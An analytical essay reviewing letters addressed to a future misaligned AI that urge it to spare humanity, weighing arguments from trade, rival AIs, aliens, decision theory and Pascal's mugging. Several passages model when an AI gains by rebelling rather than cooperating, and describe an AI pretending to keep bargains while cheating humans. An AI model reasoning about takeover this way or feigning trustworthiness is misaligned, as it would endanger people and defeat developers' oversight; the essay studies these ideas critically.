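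Greenblatt is less pessimistic. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. But he relies on the AI caring slightly about people, or on someone else rewarding it for sparing them, rather than on its need for information. He also thinks such small incentives would probably do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself. John Clark Levin, replying in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back instead of letting factories crowd them out. That makes a quiet reduction to a few thousand specimens less likely, since the AI would first have to win a war.

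### What their lives would be like

One reader of the *Appeal* had "a disturbing feeling" that its arguments reduced the risk of extinction by increasing s-risk, the risk of suffering on a vast scale. An AI that keeps people because it may need them later has no reason to make their lives worth living. In Beyman's habitat, the AI could respond to trouble by drugging the inhabitants or turning off their life support.

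Turchin quotes a Reddit user who compared the ways an AI might treat humans to the ways people treat animals. An AI might mostly leave humans alone, like wildlife, and kill some when they caused problems. It might farm them for information, put them to work like dogs and horses, or keep them as pets. People treat some of these animals very well and others terribly, but all of them survive as species.

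Turchin had already addressed s-risk in 2021, arguing that a paperclip maximizer has few reasons to torture anyone. It may want to trade humans to aliens or to the owners of a simulation, and torture would ruin the trade. He thinks torture would make sense only to blackmail a benevolent AI, and so only if the maximizer thinks there is a significant chance that one exists.

But trade protects people only if the buyer cares how the AI has treated them, and a buyer who cares is also a good target for blackmail. The same benevolent AI that would pay for healthy humans might pay to stop their suffering. Greenblatt also mentions threats as a possible reason for an AI to harm people, and expects the results to be worse than death. Whether blackmail would be more profitable than honest trade depends on whether the buyer has a firm policy against giving in.

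Turchin also tells the AI that causing unbearable suffering is irreversible, because nobody can change the past. Everything the AI does is irreversible in that sense. Past suffering limits the AI's future choices only if someone may later hold it against the AI, so this argument again depends on buyers and observers.

The informational argument may encourage suffering. If the people in the AI's simulations of history were conscious, accurate runs would include real suffering from famine, war and disease, perhaps billions of times over. The AI would not be torturing anyone for its own sake, and a buyer might never find out. A LessWrong commenter accepted that an AI would want to study humans to predict hostile aliens, but similarly objected that this motive doesn't protect people's quality of life.

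Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible would probably produce a horrible outcome. Their *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (If Anyone Builds It) describes most of the unlikely scenarios it discusses as catastrophes for humanity anyway. The *Appeal* asks for conditions no worse than today's, but neither option value nor information gives the AI a reason to grant that part of the request.

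The table shows the least an AI would have to keep to satisfy each argument, before and after it learns to scan people reliably and restore them.

| Argument | Before it can scan and restore people | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Humans may have a use nobody has thought of | A few people | Data |
| Each person holds unique information | Everyone | Data |
| Human history helps to predict alien AIs | Data and a few people | Data |
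| Consciousness may exist only in living brains | A few people | A few people |
| A few people in billions have truly original ideas | Everyone | Everyone, unless the AI can create such minds |
| The planet holds information found nowhere else | The Earth | The Earth, until the AI has recorded it |

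## Trade with humans, rival AIs and aliens

An AI that had already recorded everything it wanted to know about people might still spare them if it got something in return. The letters suggest that people could work for the AI or pay it, or that sparing them could earn it the trust of other AIs or of aliens. They also suggest that the AI could honour a bargain nobody negotiated, because people would not have built it unless they expected it to.

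### Paying for our atoms

Turchin offers to compensate the AI if it spares him and everyone else, by giving it paperclips, or whatever else it wants, equal in value to their atoms. He says he has reasons to think he can do this. The amount per person seems small, since a human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four ordinary paperclips. But an AI that controls the world's steel already owns anything he could make the paperclips from, so he would have to offer something it couldn't take, which mostly means future work.

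He also suggests that a Young AI could get what it wants by selling people treatments for ageing. People would pay a great deal for a longer life, so this is a good suggestion for an AI that still needs human factories and goodwill. Their money is no use to the AI once it can make everything itself.

According to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a master weaver who winds bobbins faster than the apprentice but leaves the winding to the apprentice, because it would take time away from the loom.

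*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the theory to a human and an AI that both want hamburgers and cat videos:

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

Suppose the human makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The human uses 10,000 joules to get the hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20. Both are better off, although the AI is at least 500 times more efficient at both tasks.

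But the AI has saved only 10 joules. If it took the human's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos. As a commenter in *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem assumes that each side can choose to be left alone. It shows that both sides do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other, but one might do better still by killing the other and taking its property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody has to pay people who can be forced to work.

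Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), which answers people who expect AI to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, and he will not pay $77 for a biscuit, however much he wants one, if he can buy it for less elsewhere. Likewise, he argues, an AI would trade us sunlight only if we could do more with the light than it could.

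Humans probably couldn't support themselves by trading their labour with a future AI. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts around the clock, or 300 watt-hours for each hour of an eight-hour working day. Crops store roughly 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, so growing the food for one hour's work takes about 30 kilowatt-hours of sunlight. Solar panels could turn that into about 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a typical industrial robot arm for more than an hour. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that it determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns, and that a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today.

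Yudkowsky argues only that the size of the Solar System is not a reason to spare us. Turchin could agree, because his point is that an AI would give up so little by sparing us that even a weak reason would be enough. But human labour does not seem to be even a weak reason once the AI can replace it.

### Ants and taxpayers

Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this to dismiss trade with a superintelligence. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want, whereas an AI could tell us what it wants. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes and finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day.

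One of Grace's examples requires no skill from the ants. If they could understand the offer, we would put honey in the garden in return for their leaving the house, because it would save us the trouble of killing them. People could similarly offer not to fight an AI, which a Young AI might value highly, since a war could destroy it. But the ants could move to the garden, whereas an AI that wanted the whole planet would have nowhere to send us. Grace accepts that AI will probably do everything people can do at some point, but she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful.

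The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an all-powerful AI might tax people instead of robbing them. Suppose it wants zinc, which people mine. If it takes everything this year, they will have little reason to mine much next year. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets each year from a moderate tax. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this year's, taxing is at least as good as robbing when

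*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *s* = 20 and *T* = 60, an AI should choose the tax if *δ* is at least one half. Thompson expects a machine that can back itself up to be that patient.

The model leaves out the possibility that the AI clears people off the land and mines the zinc itself. Suppose this would produce nothing in the first year and 70 a year after that. The AI would prefer it to the tax of 60 if *δ* were above 6/7, or about 0.86. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's model, would then give the AI a reason to remove them. Thompson answers in a footnote that the AI would have better uses for its own resources than mining, so it should leave the mining to people. This argument again relies on comparative advantage, and it has the same weakness if people use land and energy that the AI could use more efficiently.

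Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more until the AI paid them in advance. If it didn't think paying was worthwhile, the worst it would do in Thompson's model is ignore them, but an AI that wanted their land would not leave them alone. The argument is much more convincing for an AI that depends on human labour for a long time.

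### Would other AIs care how it treated us?

The *Appeal* gives the AI a reason to respect human property even if it doesn't need human labour. One day it may want to trade with other powerful AIs, which might see the killing of humanity as a breach of property rights and trust it less. The commenter who replied as a squiggle maximizer asked why other AIs would react that way.

Turchin says that one can judge people's morals by how they treat pets, children and employees. An AI's treatment of humans would similarly show what it does when nobody can stop it. An AI that keeps its word only to those who can punish it will still keep its word to an equal, so the equal should worry mainly about what will happen if it falls behind. An AI that might one day be weaker than its partner therefore has good reason to ask how that partner treated the last weak party it dealt with. Many AIs could have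 this worry, since Turchin tells each AI that it is probably one of several and doesn't know how it will rank among them.

Sparing people might not reassure rival AIs or aliens much. Suppose half of all AIs keep their word to everyone and the other half only to those who can punish them. If the second kind always killed their makers, an AI that spared its makers would clearly be of the first kind. But if sparing them takes only a millionth of an AI's resources, the second kind will also do it whenever a good reputation is worth more than that. An observer who saw an AI spare its makers would then still think both kinds equally likely. The letters emphasize how few resources it would take to keep us alive, but that makes sparing us weaker evidence that an AI can be trusted.

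Killing us could still damage an AI's reputation with other AIs. Clean clothes at a job interview prove very little about an applicant, but filthy ones may lose them the job. If other AIs saw killing one's makers the way an interviewer sees filthy clothes, even a completely selfish AI would avoid it.

They might not see it that way, because a group can respect property among its own members and deny it to outsiders. European colonists enforced contracts with each other while taking land from Native Americans, and extensive trade between the two groups didn't prevent this. When a commenter in *Comparative advantage and AI* wrote that "we" hadn't traded much with Native Americans, another called this "wildly mistaken".

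AIs may also have better evidence about each other than their histories. They might be able to inspect each other's code or, as Turchin proposes, merge into a single AI whose goal combines theirs in proportion to the resources each brings. An AI that could verify a partner's commitments directly would have little need to know what had happened to the partner's makers.

### Aliens as an audience

Aliens might be more sympathetic, especially if they had evolved as we did. The *Appeal* suggests that they would be more willing to trust an AI that had treated biological life well, and that humans could act as its ambassadors. It also argues that the AI should keep us alive instead of recreating us when it needs us, because the aliens may have picked up our radio signals or already be watching the Earth, and might know that the ambassadors were copies of people the AI had killed.

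Soares thinks a paperclip maximizer might instead store scans of human minds in case it met aliens willing to buy them, and that kind aliens might then give us somewhere to live. He describes this as relying on the aliens' competence and compassion, not as trading with the AI. Everyone would also be dead until aliens bought the scans.

The *Appeal* considers aliens who might feel related to us, either because they descend from an earlier technological species on Earth or because they evolved on another planet from the same microbes that brought life here. In the second case, their ancestors would have separated from ours before life reached Earth, so we would be more closely related to every bacterium on this planet than to them. An AI worried about offending these aliens could therefore spare only the bacteria.

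Aliens who valued life would probably be more concerned about what a paperclip maximizer would do to other civilizations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, that a superintelligence would probably prevent other civilizations from existing in its part of the universe. They imagine it tearing apart the stars of young alien civilizations for energy. Sparing one planet would hardly make its neighbours trust it, since their stars would be next. If a similar AI had already replaced the aliens, it probably wouldn't care about biological life at all.

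The *Appeal* also suggests that powerful aliens might want the universe left roughly as it is, which would explain why they haven't used up the Sun's energy. But such aliens would object to a Solar System full of paperclips whether or not it contained humans. To satisfy them, the AI would have to give up most of its plans, which is far more than the letters ask.

### A warning to Andromeda

A 2025 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum is for humans to contact aliens before an AI does. An AI might spread fastest by transmitting a malicious program to other civilizations, so humans would warn them not to run or build anything sent from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI controlled it. Humans would also ask the aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for AIs that aliens had built.

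The message is partly meant for our own AI, which would gain less from a takeover if the aliens were warned. Suppose an AI could get 50 units of whatever it wants by cooperating with people, or 100 by taking over, with a 51 per cent chance of success. A takeover is worth 51 on average, so the AI should rebel. If the warning cut the gain from a successful takeover to 97, the attempt would be worth about 49.5, and the AI should cooperate. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of success would rebel in either case, so the warning would influence only an AI that was close to undecided.

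The proposal recommends aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away. The AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody there had been listening. Critics on the forum objected that the signal would need far too much energy, and that any aliens worth warning probably knew about us already. A supporter compared sending the signal to shouting through an open window that a man called Jack is about to kill you, which may make Jack hesitate even though you don't know whether the police are outside.

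However, Jack knows that police exist, while the broadcast would give an AI no new evidence that aliens do. The AI could also work out for itself whether anyone in Andromeda was likely to detect the broadcast. Anyone who did would have no easy way of checking how the AI had treated its creators.

### The AI Elf and the hitchhiker

"AI Elf" is Turchin's name for a bargain between people and an AI they have not yet built. He replaces the punishment in Roko's basilisk with a reward for those who help to create the AI. He thinks that giving helpers two million dollars and everyone else one million would in effect punish everyone else, so he makes the reward the same for everybody: the AI's benevolence. In return, people would build the AI as soon as possible and reasonably safely, without constraints that would damage its future development. If they expected nothing from the AI, they would ban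 AI research instead.

People who took the deal seriously would hurry to build the AI that Turchin's message is supposed to restrain. This conflicts with his priorities, since he ranks preventing or delaying AI above sending it messages.

The AI would also have to keep its side of the bargain after it had already benefited. Turchin compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in a desert without cash. A selfish driver offers a lift in return for payment in town, but once there the traveller will have no selfish reason to pay. A driver who is good at reading people foresees this and leaves the traveller to die, so only people who really would pay get out of the desert. In Turchin's comparison, the AI corresponds to the traveller, its existence to the lift and its benevolence to the payment.

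The comparison can be made exact. Let *a* be the chance that people build a particular AI if it is one that would repay them, and *b* the chance that they build it if it is not. Let *k* be the share of its resources that it would repay. An AI that judges its policy by these chances should repay people if

*a*(1 − *k*) > *b*.

Turchin asks for a thousandth, so *b* would have to be less than 99.9 per cent of *a*. People would only need to judge AIs slightly better than chance. But if they were equally likely to build the AI either way, it should repay nothing.

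Turchin acknowledges that somebody may build an AI whatever he does, but replies that it would be a different AI, with different training data and goals, so each particular AI still owes its existence to the people who chose to make it. That is true, but it doesn't make *b* smaller than *a*, because developers might choose a design that was faster or cheaper to train, with no idea which design would repay them.

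### Soares on decision theory

Soares has argued at length that decision theory doesn't entitle us to good treatment. He favours a family of theories on which the traveller should pay and the twins in separate cells should press their buttons. But an agent that follows these theories pays because the driver's decision depends on whether it would pay, not out of gratitude. If its partner were a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent would take whatever it could get, because the rock would do the same thing regardless.

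He thinks people who build a dangerous AI will be much like the rock. They will release it because a competitor is close behind, or because they have looked at it and guessed that it is trustworthy. To be more like the driver, they would have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it would return the favor or was only pretending that it would.

The AI would have good reason to pretend. Soares imagines a paperclip maximizer with a password hidden in an obscure part of its code. An alien superintelligence could find the password, proving that it understood the AI well enough to be worth dealing with honestly. People would miss the password, so the AI could cheat them and still trade with anyone clever enough to find it. He adds that people who could read an AI's mind that thoroughly could probably build a friendly one, and wouldn't need the deal.

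One reply, based on the formula, is that even a tiny dependence between the two choices would be enough if people asked for only a tiny share. Soares considers a request for one star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe by his estimate. He guesses that a superintelligence could study how people had made their decision and become sure enough to refuse even that, provided they really had been looking in the wrong place. It would need much less certainty to refuse the millionth that Turchin usually asks for.

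One commenter saw a more hopeful possibility in updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. An agent choosing from an early enough point might not know which agent it was going to be, and might choose a policy of helping others in case it turned out to be one of them. The commenter called this the most plausible route to a good outcome but did not claim it was likely. Another commenter asked why an AI that already knew it wanted paperclips would adopt this point of view.

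An AI also might not use any of these theories. *On Functional Decision Theory* is by a philosopher who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on their version and thinks their account is wrong. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who follow such theories won't necessarily acquire more resources, so competition between AIs may not favour them. An AI that considered only what its own actions cause would never pay the driver. The AI Elf deal therefore requires an AI with the right decision theory and people who can predict it.

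### Humans in other branches

The *Appeal* also says that people in other branches of the quantum multiverse might find a way to reach our branch and retaliate if the AI killed us. In standard quantum mechanics, branches have no practical way to affect each other once they have separated, so this is a very weak threat.

The more serious suggestion is an acausal trade. People who survive in another branch could create AIs like ours, find out what they want and predict whether they would spare humanity. If the survivors predicted that our AI would keep us alive in this branch, they would do what it wanted in theirs. Matolcsi's simulators would similarly reward an AI with planets. An AI that cared only about paperclips in its own branch would not be interested in the offer.

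The survivors would also need a reason to make the trade. Soares points out that they already have a universe where they can create happy lives. If they filled half of it with paperclips in exchange for our AI devoting half of this one to happy lives, they would end up with no more happy lives than they could have created by using all of theirs. They would gain only if they valued our survival more than anything else they could do with the same resources. That seems possible if they ask for a single planet for people who would otherwise die, but much less likely if they ask for half a universe.

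Even then, the survivors would have to know what to offer. Different accidents in training could produce AIs with very different goals, and most wouldn't want paperclips. The survivors would have to divide what they offer among a huge variety of AIs, and each AI would have to predict its share.

### Deals that people could enforce

People could avoid many of these problems by making an ordinary deal while they could still refuse. In Thompson's simplest case, the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it because people can punish theft. The threat is credible if people would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it keep the zinc. They might fine it, cut off some of its computing power or keep a bond it had posted for good behaviour. Another proposal is to let AIs own property and trade legally. A paperclip maximizer of roughly human ability could then buy paperclips openly, without risking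 being caught and shut down.

Suppose an AI has a chance *q* of taking over successfully and would lose everything if it failed. People offer it a share *k* of all resources in return for cooperating, and it gives them a chance *c* of keeping their promise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept when

*ck* > *q*.

If *q* is 1 per cent and *c* is one half, an offer of slightly more than 2 per cent is enough. If *q* is 60 per cent, no offer is enough, because even a promise of everything would be worth only 50 per cent. An AI with more modest aims might accept much less, but it would still have to believe the promise.

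A letter can describe an offer but do little to make it believable. Its writers don't own the resources they would need, and they can't commit the companies and governments that do. Developers could raise *c* by keeping their promises to earlier AIs and by giving money to trustees so that the developers couldn't take it back. They would also need a way to check that the AI was keeping its side of the deal, and they would have to make the offer early, while *q* was still low. Turchin writes to an AI that has already escaped human control, by which time *q* may be too high for any payment to compete with a takeover.

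## Do many weak reasons add up to a strong one?

An AI that doubts each of the letters' reasons might still be persuaded by the whole list. Turchin admits that most of his arguments for obedience are weak, but he includes every independent argument he can find, "hoping that at least one will work". Miller and his co-authors likewise accept that some of theirs will be irrelevant. A more recent document, *Forget-me-not*, by a junior AI specialist at a Polish university, also presents around 40 arguments, in more than 40 pages.

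Suppose that each of 40 reasons has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that they are independent, so finding out that one is wrong reveals nothing about the others. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent.

If the 40 reasons are all versions of a single idea and stand or fall together, the chance stays at 1 per cent. Between these extremes, it depends on how many separate ideas there are:

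| Separate ideas behind the 40 reasons | Chance that at least one reason is right |
|---|---|
| 40 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1% |

A reason can be right without persuading anyone. Turchin estimates only about a 1 per cent chance that his whole message would make an unsafe AI safer. If his 40 arguments worked independently, each would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding. So either he thinks each argument is very weak, or he expects an AI that rejects one to reject most of the others.

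The combined weight of the reasons hardly matters to an AI that simply multiplies chances by stakes. A single reason with a 1 per cent chance of saving it from ruin would justify using 1 per cent of its resources, which is 10,000 times the millionth that Turchin usually asks for. The combined weight matters more if sparing people takes a large share of the AI's resources, as it might in a race, or if the AI ignores chances below some threshold.

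Turchin also adds up the possible uses of humans. He says that many are hard to calculate, but concludes that it is "safe to say" humans are worth 1 per cent of all the resources available to an AI. He doesn't show how he gets this figure, and a long list of uses can still have a small total value. For example, forty uses each worth a billionth of those resources would add up to one part in 25 million.

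### Reasons that share a premise

Many of the reasons require an unseen observer who cares how the AI treats humans and can reward or punish it. The observer might be the owner of a simulation, God, an alien, a hidden AI with human values or someone in another branch of the multiverse. Turchin says that living among watching aliens would be "very similar to the situation of living in a simulation".

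These observers could exist independently of each other, but the reasons also depend on what the observers want. Suppose ten reasons, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right, all require that powerful observers tend to care about creatures like us. Suppose this premise has a 2 per cent chance of being true and, if it is true, each reason has an even chance of being right. If the reasons were fully independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 9.6 per cent. Because they share a premise, that chance can't be more than 2 per cent, however many observers the list includes.

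The same evidence can also count against all the observers. People have lived through wars and famines without any obvious intervention. Turchin concedes that aliens clearly don't care about individual lives, because people still die, but he thinks they may value the Earth and its civilization as a whole. That possibility might deter an AI from exterminating humanity, but not from killing most people.

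Most of Turchin's reasons for preserving human consciousness assume that human minds have something a machine can't copy, such as a soul, contact with spirits or the power to keep the universe in existence. He describes the reasons as "more or less mutually independent", but an AI that became confident it could explain and reproduce human minds would reject most of them together.

Other arguments need neither premise. The AI may depend on people to run its power stations, may have misunderstood its goal, or may need human history to predict what aliens will build. The letters contain roughly five to ten separate ideas. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right would be about 5 to 10 per cent.

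### Remote reasons to kill

The standard objection to Pascal's wager also applies to the letters, because for each remote reason to spare humans there may be one to kill them. Turchin cites another writer, Darklight, who suggested that a benevolent superintelligence may already dominate the universe, making it futile for an AI to oppose its goals. Turchin notes that this argument could backfire if the AI decided that a rogue superintelligence was in charge instead. He also mentions "berserkers", hypothetical alien robots that destroy civilizations as they approach the level of self-improving AI. An AI that feared berserkers might want to silence humans before their radio signals attracted attention.

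A commenter on the *Appeal* wrote that one could challenge its assumptions with "similarly (im)plausible assumptions". Alex Beyman challenged many of the *Appeal*'s arguments this way in his reply to Miller.

Let *p* be the chance that sparing humans saves the AI from a loss *S*, let *r* be the chance that killing them saves it from an equally large loss, and let *c* be what it gives up by sparing them. Sparing them is the better choice if

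(*p* − *r*)*S* > *c*.

If *S* is everything the AI could achieve and *c* is a millionth of that, then *p* must exceed *r* by more than one in a million. With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.9 per cent, the difference is a thousand times what is needed. But if *r* is 1.1 per cent, the AI should kill everyone even if sparing them took no resources. Turchin works hard to show that *c* is tiny, but when *c* is tiny, the AI's decision depends almost entirely on which of two very speculative chances is larger.

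The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. Human simulators would favour an AI that spared people, but there is much less reason to assume that God or aliens would.

Turchin replies that killing is irreversible, while sparing people keeps both options open. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a hidden reason to spare humans and a separate 1 per cent chance of a hidden reason to kill them. Acting on a real reason is worth 100 units to the AI, which will eventually learn which reasons are real. Killing now is worth 1 unit on average, because the AI gains only if the reason to kill is real. Waiting is worth about 2, because the AI can act on either reason once it knows more. So Turchin is right that the reasons don't cancel out, as long as the AI loses less than 1 unit by waiting.

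This advantage disappears if the AI never learns the truth, and Turchin says that God can't be rationally known. It also disappears if the reason to kill has a deadline. A jealous god might punish any AI that let humans live past a certain date, or the berserkers might arrive before the AI had finished its research. In these cases, waiting and killing are each worth about 1 unit, so any loss from waiting makes killing the better choice. Turchin's reply therefore works best for ordinary discoveries, such as a new use for humans, and worst for the supernatural possibilities that most resemble Pascal's original wager.

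### Ignoring very small chances

An AI might instead ignore remote possibilities. Turchin expects this objection, and the philosopher Petra Kosonen examines the problem behind it in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If Pascal thinks this is too unlikely to be worth the money, the stranger can keep promising more days until the offer is worth taking. An agent that multiplies chances by payoffs, with no limit on how good an outcome can be, may have to pay. Turchin makes a similar offer when he says he can give any AI infinite utility.

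In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The difficulty is deciding what counts as very small:

- **Buffon**, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.
- **Condorcet**, a mathematician of the same period, chose 1 in 144,768.
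- **Monton** chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on the chance of a coin landing tails 50 times in a row.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a threshold of one in a million. An AI using any of these thresholds could not ignore a 1 per cent chance, or the half per cent that Turchin gives to the kind of test that matters. Even 0.001, the highest probability he gives to any of his claims about consciousness, is ten times Buffon's threshold.

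But an AI might give the reasons much lower probabilities than Turchin does. Suppose it gives each of 40 independent reasons a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right and uses Buffon's threshold. It will ignore them all if it considers them one at a time, but if it considers them together, the chance that at least one is right is about 1 in 2,500, which is too large to ignore. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls ignoring chances below a threshold "partition-sensitive", because an agent's choices then depend on how it divides up the possibilities.

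Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives an example of how ignoring unlikely outcomes can go wrong. Someone picks a whole number at random between −1 and some enormous number, and you receive that many dollars. Each number is unlikely enough to ignore, but the game is clearly worth playing.

One solution Kosonen considers is to count outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to another. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't care whether simulators, aliens or a hidden trap destroyed it, if it had made the same number of paperclips in each case. It should therefore add up these chances before deciding whether to ignore them, as Turchin would like, but it should do the same with the remote reasons to kill humanity.

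Ignoring small chances causes other problems. Under the simplest version of this policy, a tiny chance of winning a million dollars is worth no more than no chance. Kosonen shows that more plausible versions avoid this problem but can leave an agent open to a series of trades that is certain to lose it money. A superintelligence might reject the policy for that reason, but its developers might still build it in to protect the superintelligence from manipulation.

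Another approach is to ignore outlandish possibilities but not merely improbable ones. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. A man offers to save a quadrillion people by magic, and a warlord offers to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Both offers are very unlikely to help anyone, but snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, while a working spell would force us to abandon it. Kaczmarek therefore thinks we may ignore the man's offer but not the warlord's.

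An AI that followed this rule could ignore souls, spirits and the collapse of the universe, however many such reasons Turchin listed, but not the possibility of a hidden off-switch or a secret rival. Kaczmarek treats the possibility of being a brain in a vat as outlandish for a person, but a simulated test would be ordinary for an AI whose developers had trained it in simulations. The rule would remove many of the letters' weakest reasons and keep some of their best.

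### Can weak arguments harm strong ones?

In 2017, a reader of Turchin's message suspected that an AI would have a "bullshit detector" and wanted to avoid setting it off. Turchin asked why, since humanity would already be doomed if it faced a fully developed paperclip maximizer. The reader answered that the arguments in question were more likely to damage the message's credibility, which could weaken its other arguments, than to work. This is a good answer if the message also contains arguments that might have succeeded on their own. Suppose the best argument alone has a 1 per cent chance of persuading the AI, and adding the weak ones reduces this to half a per cent. The weak arguments would have to persuade the AI half a per cent of the time themselves to make up for the damage.

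When the AI can't check a claim for itself, the writers' word is weak evidence because they want to live. Listing 40 such claims instead of a few adds little, because they all depend on the word of the same biased source.

Experiments on human readers give some support to the worry about weak arguments. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch asked people to rate their attitudes to various proposals on a five-point scale. When a politician argued that a new railway line would save passengers half an hour, readers gave the project 3.75 on average. When he also mentioned fewer curves, less noise and less vibration, the average fell to 3.47. This suggests readers averaged the arguments instead of adding them up.

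In another of their experiments, young adults read an advertisement for an annual health check. The strong argument was that the check could detect heart disease and other disorders early. The weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a chance to take a break from the daily routine.

| Arguments for the health check | Average attitude, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The strong argument alone | 3.56 |
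| The strong argument and three clearly weak ones | 3.11 |
| The strong argument and three moderate ones | 4.07 |

Moderate arguments therefore helped, while clearly weak ones did harm. An argument about human history might strengthen Turchin's case, but one about UFOs might weaken it. However, the weak arguments always came before the strong one, and the participants didn't care much about the topics.

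In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia studied lists that public agencies and a charity had written to encourage people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. They found that including even mildly strong reasons made the lists less persuasive. In the smoking example, better-smelling clothes appear alongside a lower risk of lung cancer.

Other experiments have found instead that more arguments are more persuasive. The Rotman School of Management describes one in which people thought a defendant more likely to be guilty when the prosecution gave more arguments. In another, readers with little interest in a campus policy found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. *When Less is More*, which includes arguments about AI regulation, reports a dilution effect in its first study that its second did not reproduce. In its third, adding a weak argument against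 people's initial position made the case less persuasive overall. That is closer to the letters' situation, since they are meant for an AI inclined to kill.

None of these experiments shows how an AI would respond. An AI that reasoned well wouldn't average the arguments, because a bad argument about souls doesn't affect whether the AI needs people to run its power stations. It could judge each argument separately and act on the best one.

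Even a perfect reasoner might take the weak arguments as a sign that there are few strong ones, though. If people trying to save their lives search for a year and still resort to arguments about UFOs, they may not have found much that is better. Turchin reduces this problem by saying that he includes weak arguments on purpose, so the AI can't assume he ran out of good ones.

A Young AI might not reason so well. If its developers trained it on human writing, it might judge a text by its worst parts, as people tend to. It would also be short of time, and might stop reading before it reached the better arguments. A short letter would be safest for such a reader, with the strongest arguments first and the strange ones in a separate document.

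## Can a published letter change what an AI does?

The objection Turchin heard most often is that all the letters are useless, because an AI capable enough to threaten humanity will be much better than people at working out whether to spare them. It will already know any good reasons the letters contain, and reading reasons it has already rejected won't change its decision.

Turchin replied to one commenter that the Young AI he is writing to may have to act before it has time to think everything through, and that his message includes commitments the AI could not have deduced. He added that an AI that already knows all his arguments must have built a model of his mind, "so I am immortal :)".

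### What a clever reader could still learn

One reader suggested telling the AI that there may be reasons for benevolence it hasn't considered, and leaving it to find them. Turchin replied that even three minutes could be a long time for a Young AI. That is a good answer if the AI is in a race, but his message saves only the time needed to find the arguments, and the AI still has to check them. It could quickly confirm that it needs people to run its power stations. Working out who might be simulating it would take much longer, and an AI in a hurry might skip the question.

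The AI also has to understand the message. Another reader thought any dangerous, rapidly improving AI would be too alien to communicate with. Turchin answered that an AI unable to understand human language probably wouldn't be dangerous. So far he looks right, since many of the most capable AI systems are language models that learned from human writing.

Turchin's point about commitments answers the objection better, since an AI can't deduce from decision theory what people have promised. But he can't speak for the developers who would have to keep those promises, so an AI would learn more from evidence of what the developers had built.

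The artist George Widener, whom Turchin mentions as a predecessor, offers an AI something new in another way. He uses digits to make complex pictures that he thinks only a future AI will be able to solve, and he hopes it will spare people because they are entertaining. A superintelligence couldn't have seen the pictures before he made them, but it might solve them all in a moment and want no more.

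The remark about immortality is partly a joke, as the smiley suggests. An AI can find an argument without modelling the person who first made it, just as a student can prove Pythagoras's theorem without knowing anything about Pythagoras. Even if the AI did model Turchin in detail, it could delete the model a second later, and modelling him would not make anyone else safer.

None of these replies helps with a mature AI that has considered and rejected the arguments. One commenter on the *Appeal* agreed that it would be too late to argue with a fully formed superintelligence, but saw an "outside chance" that such posts could influence an AI through its training data.

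### Persuasion and training

A letter could affect an AI in two ways. The AI might read the letter, weigh its arguments and change its plans. Or the letter might be in the pretraining data and help form the AI's habits before the AI has any plans.

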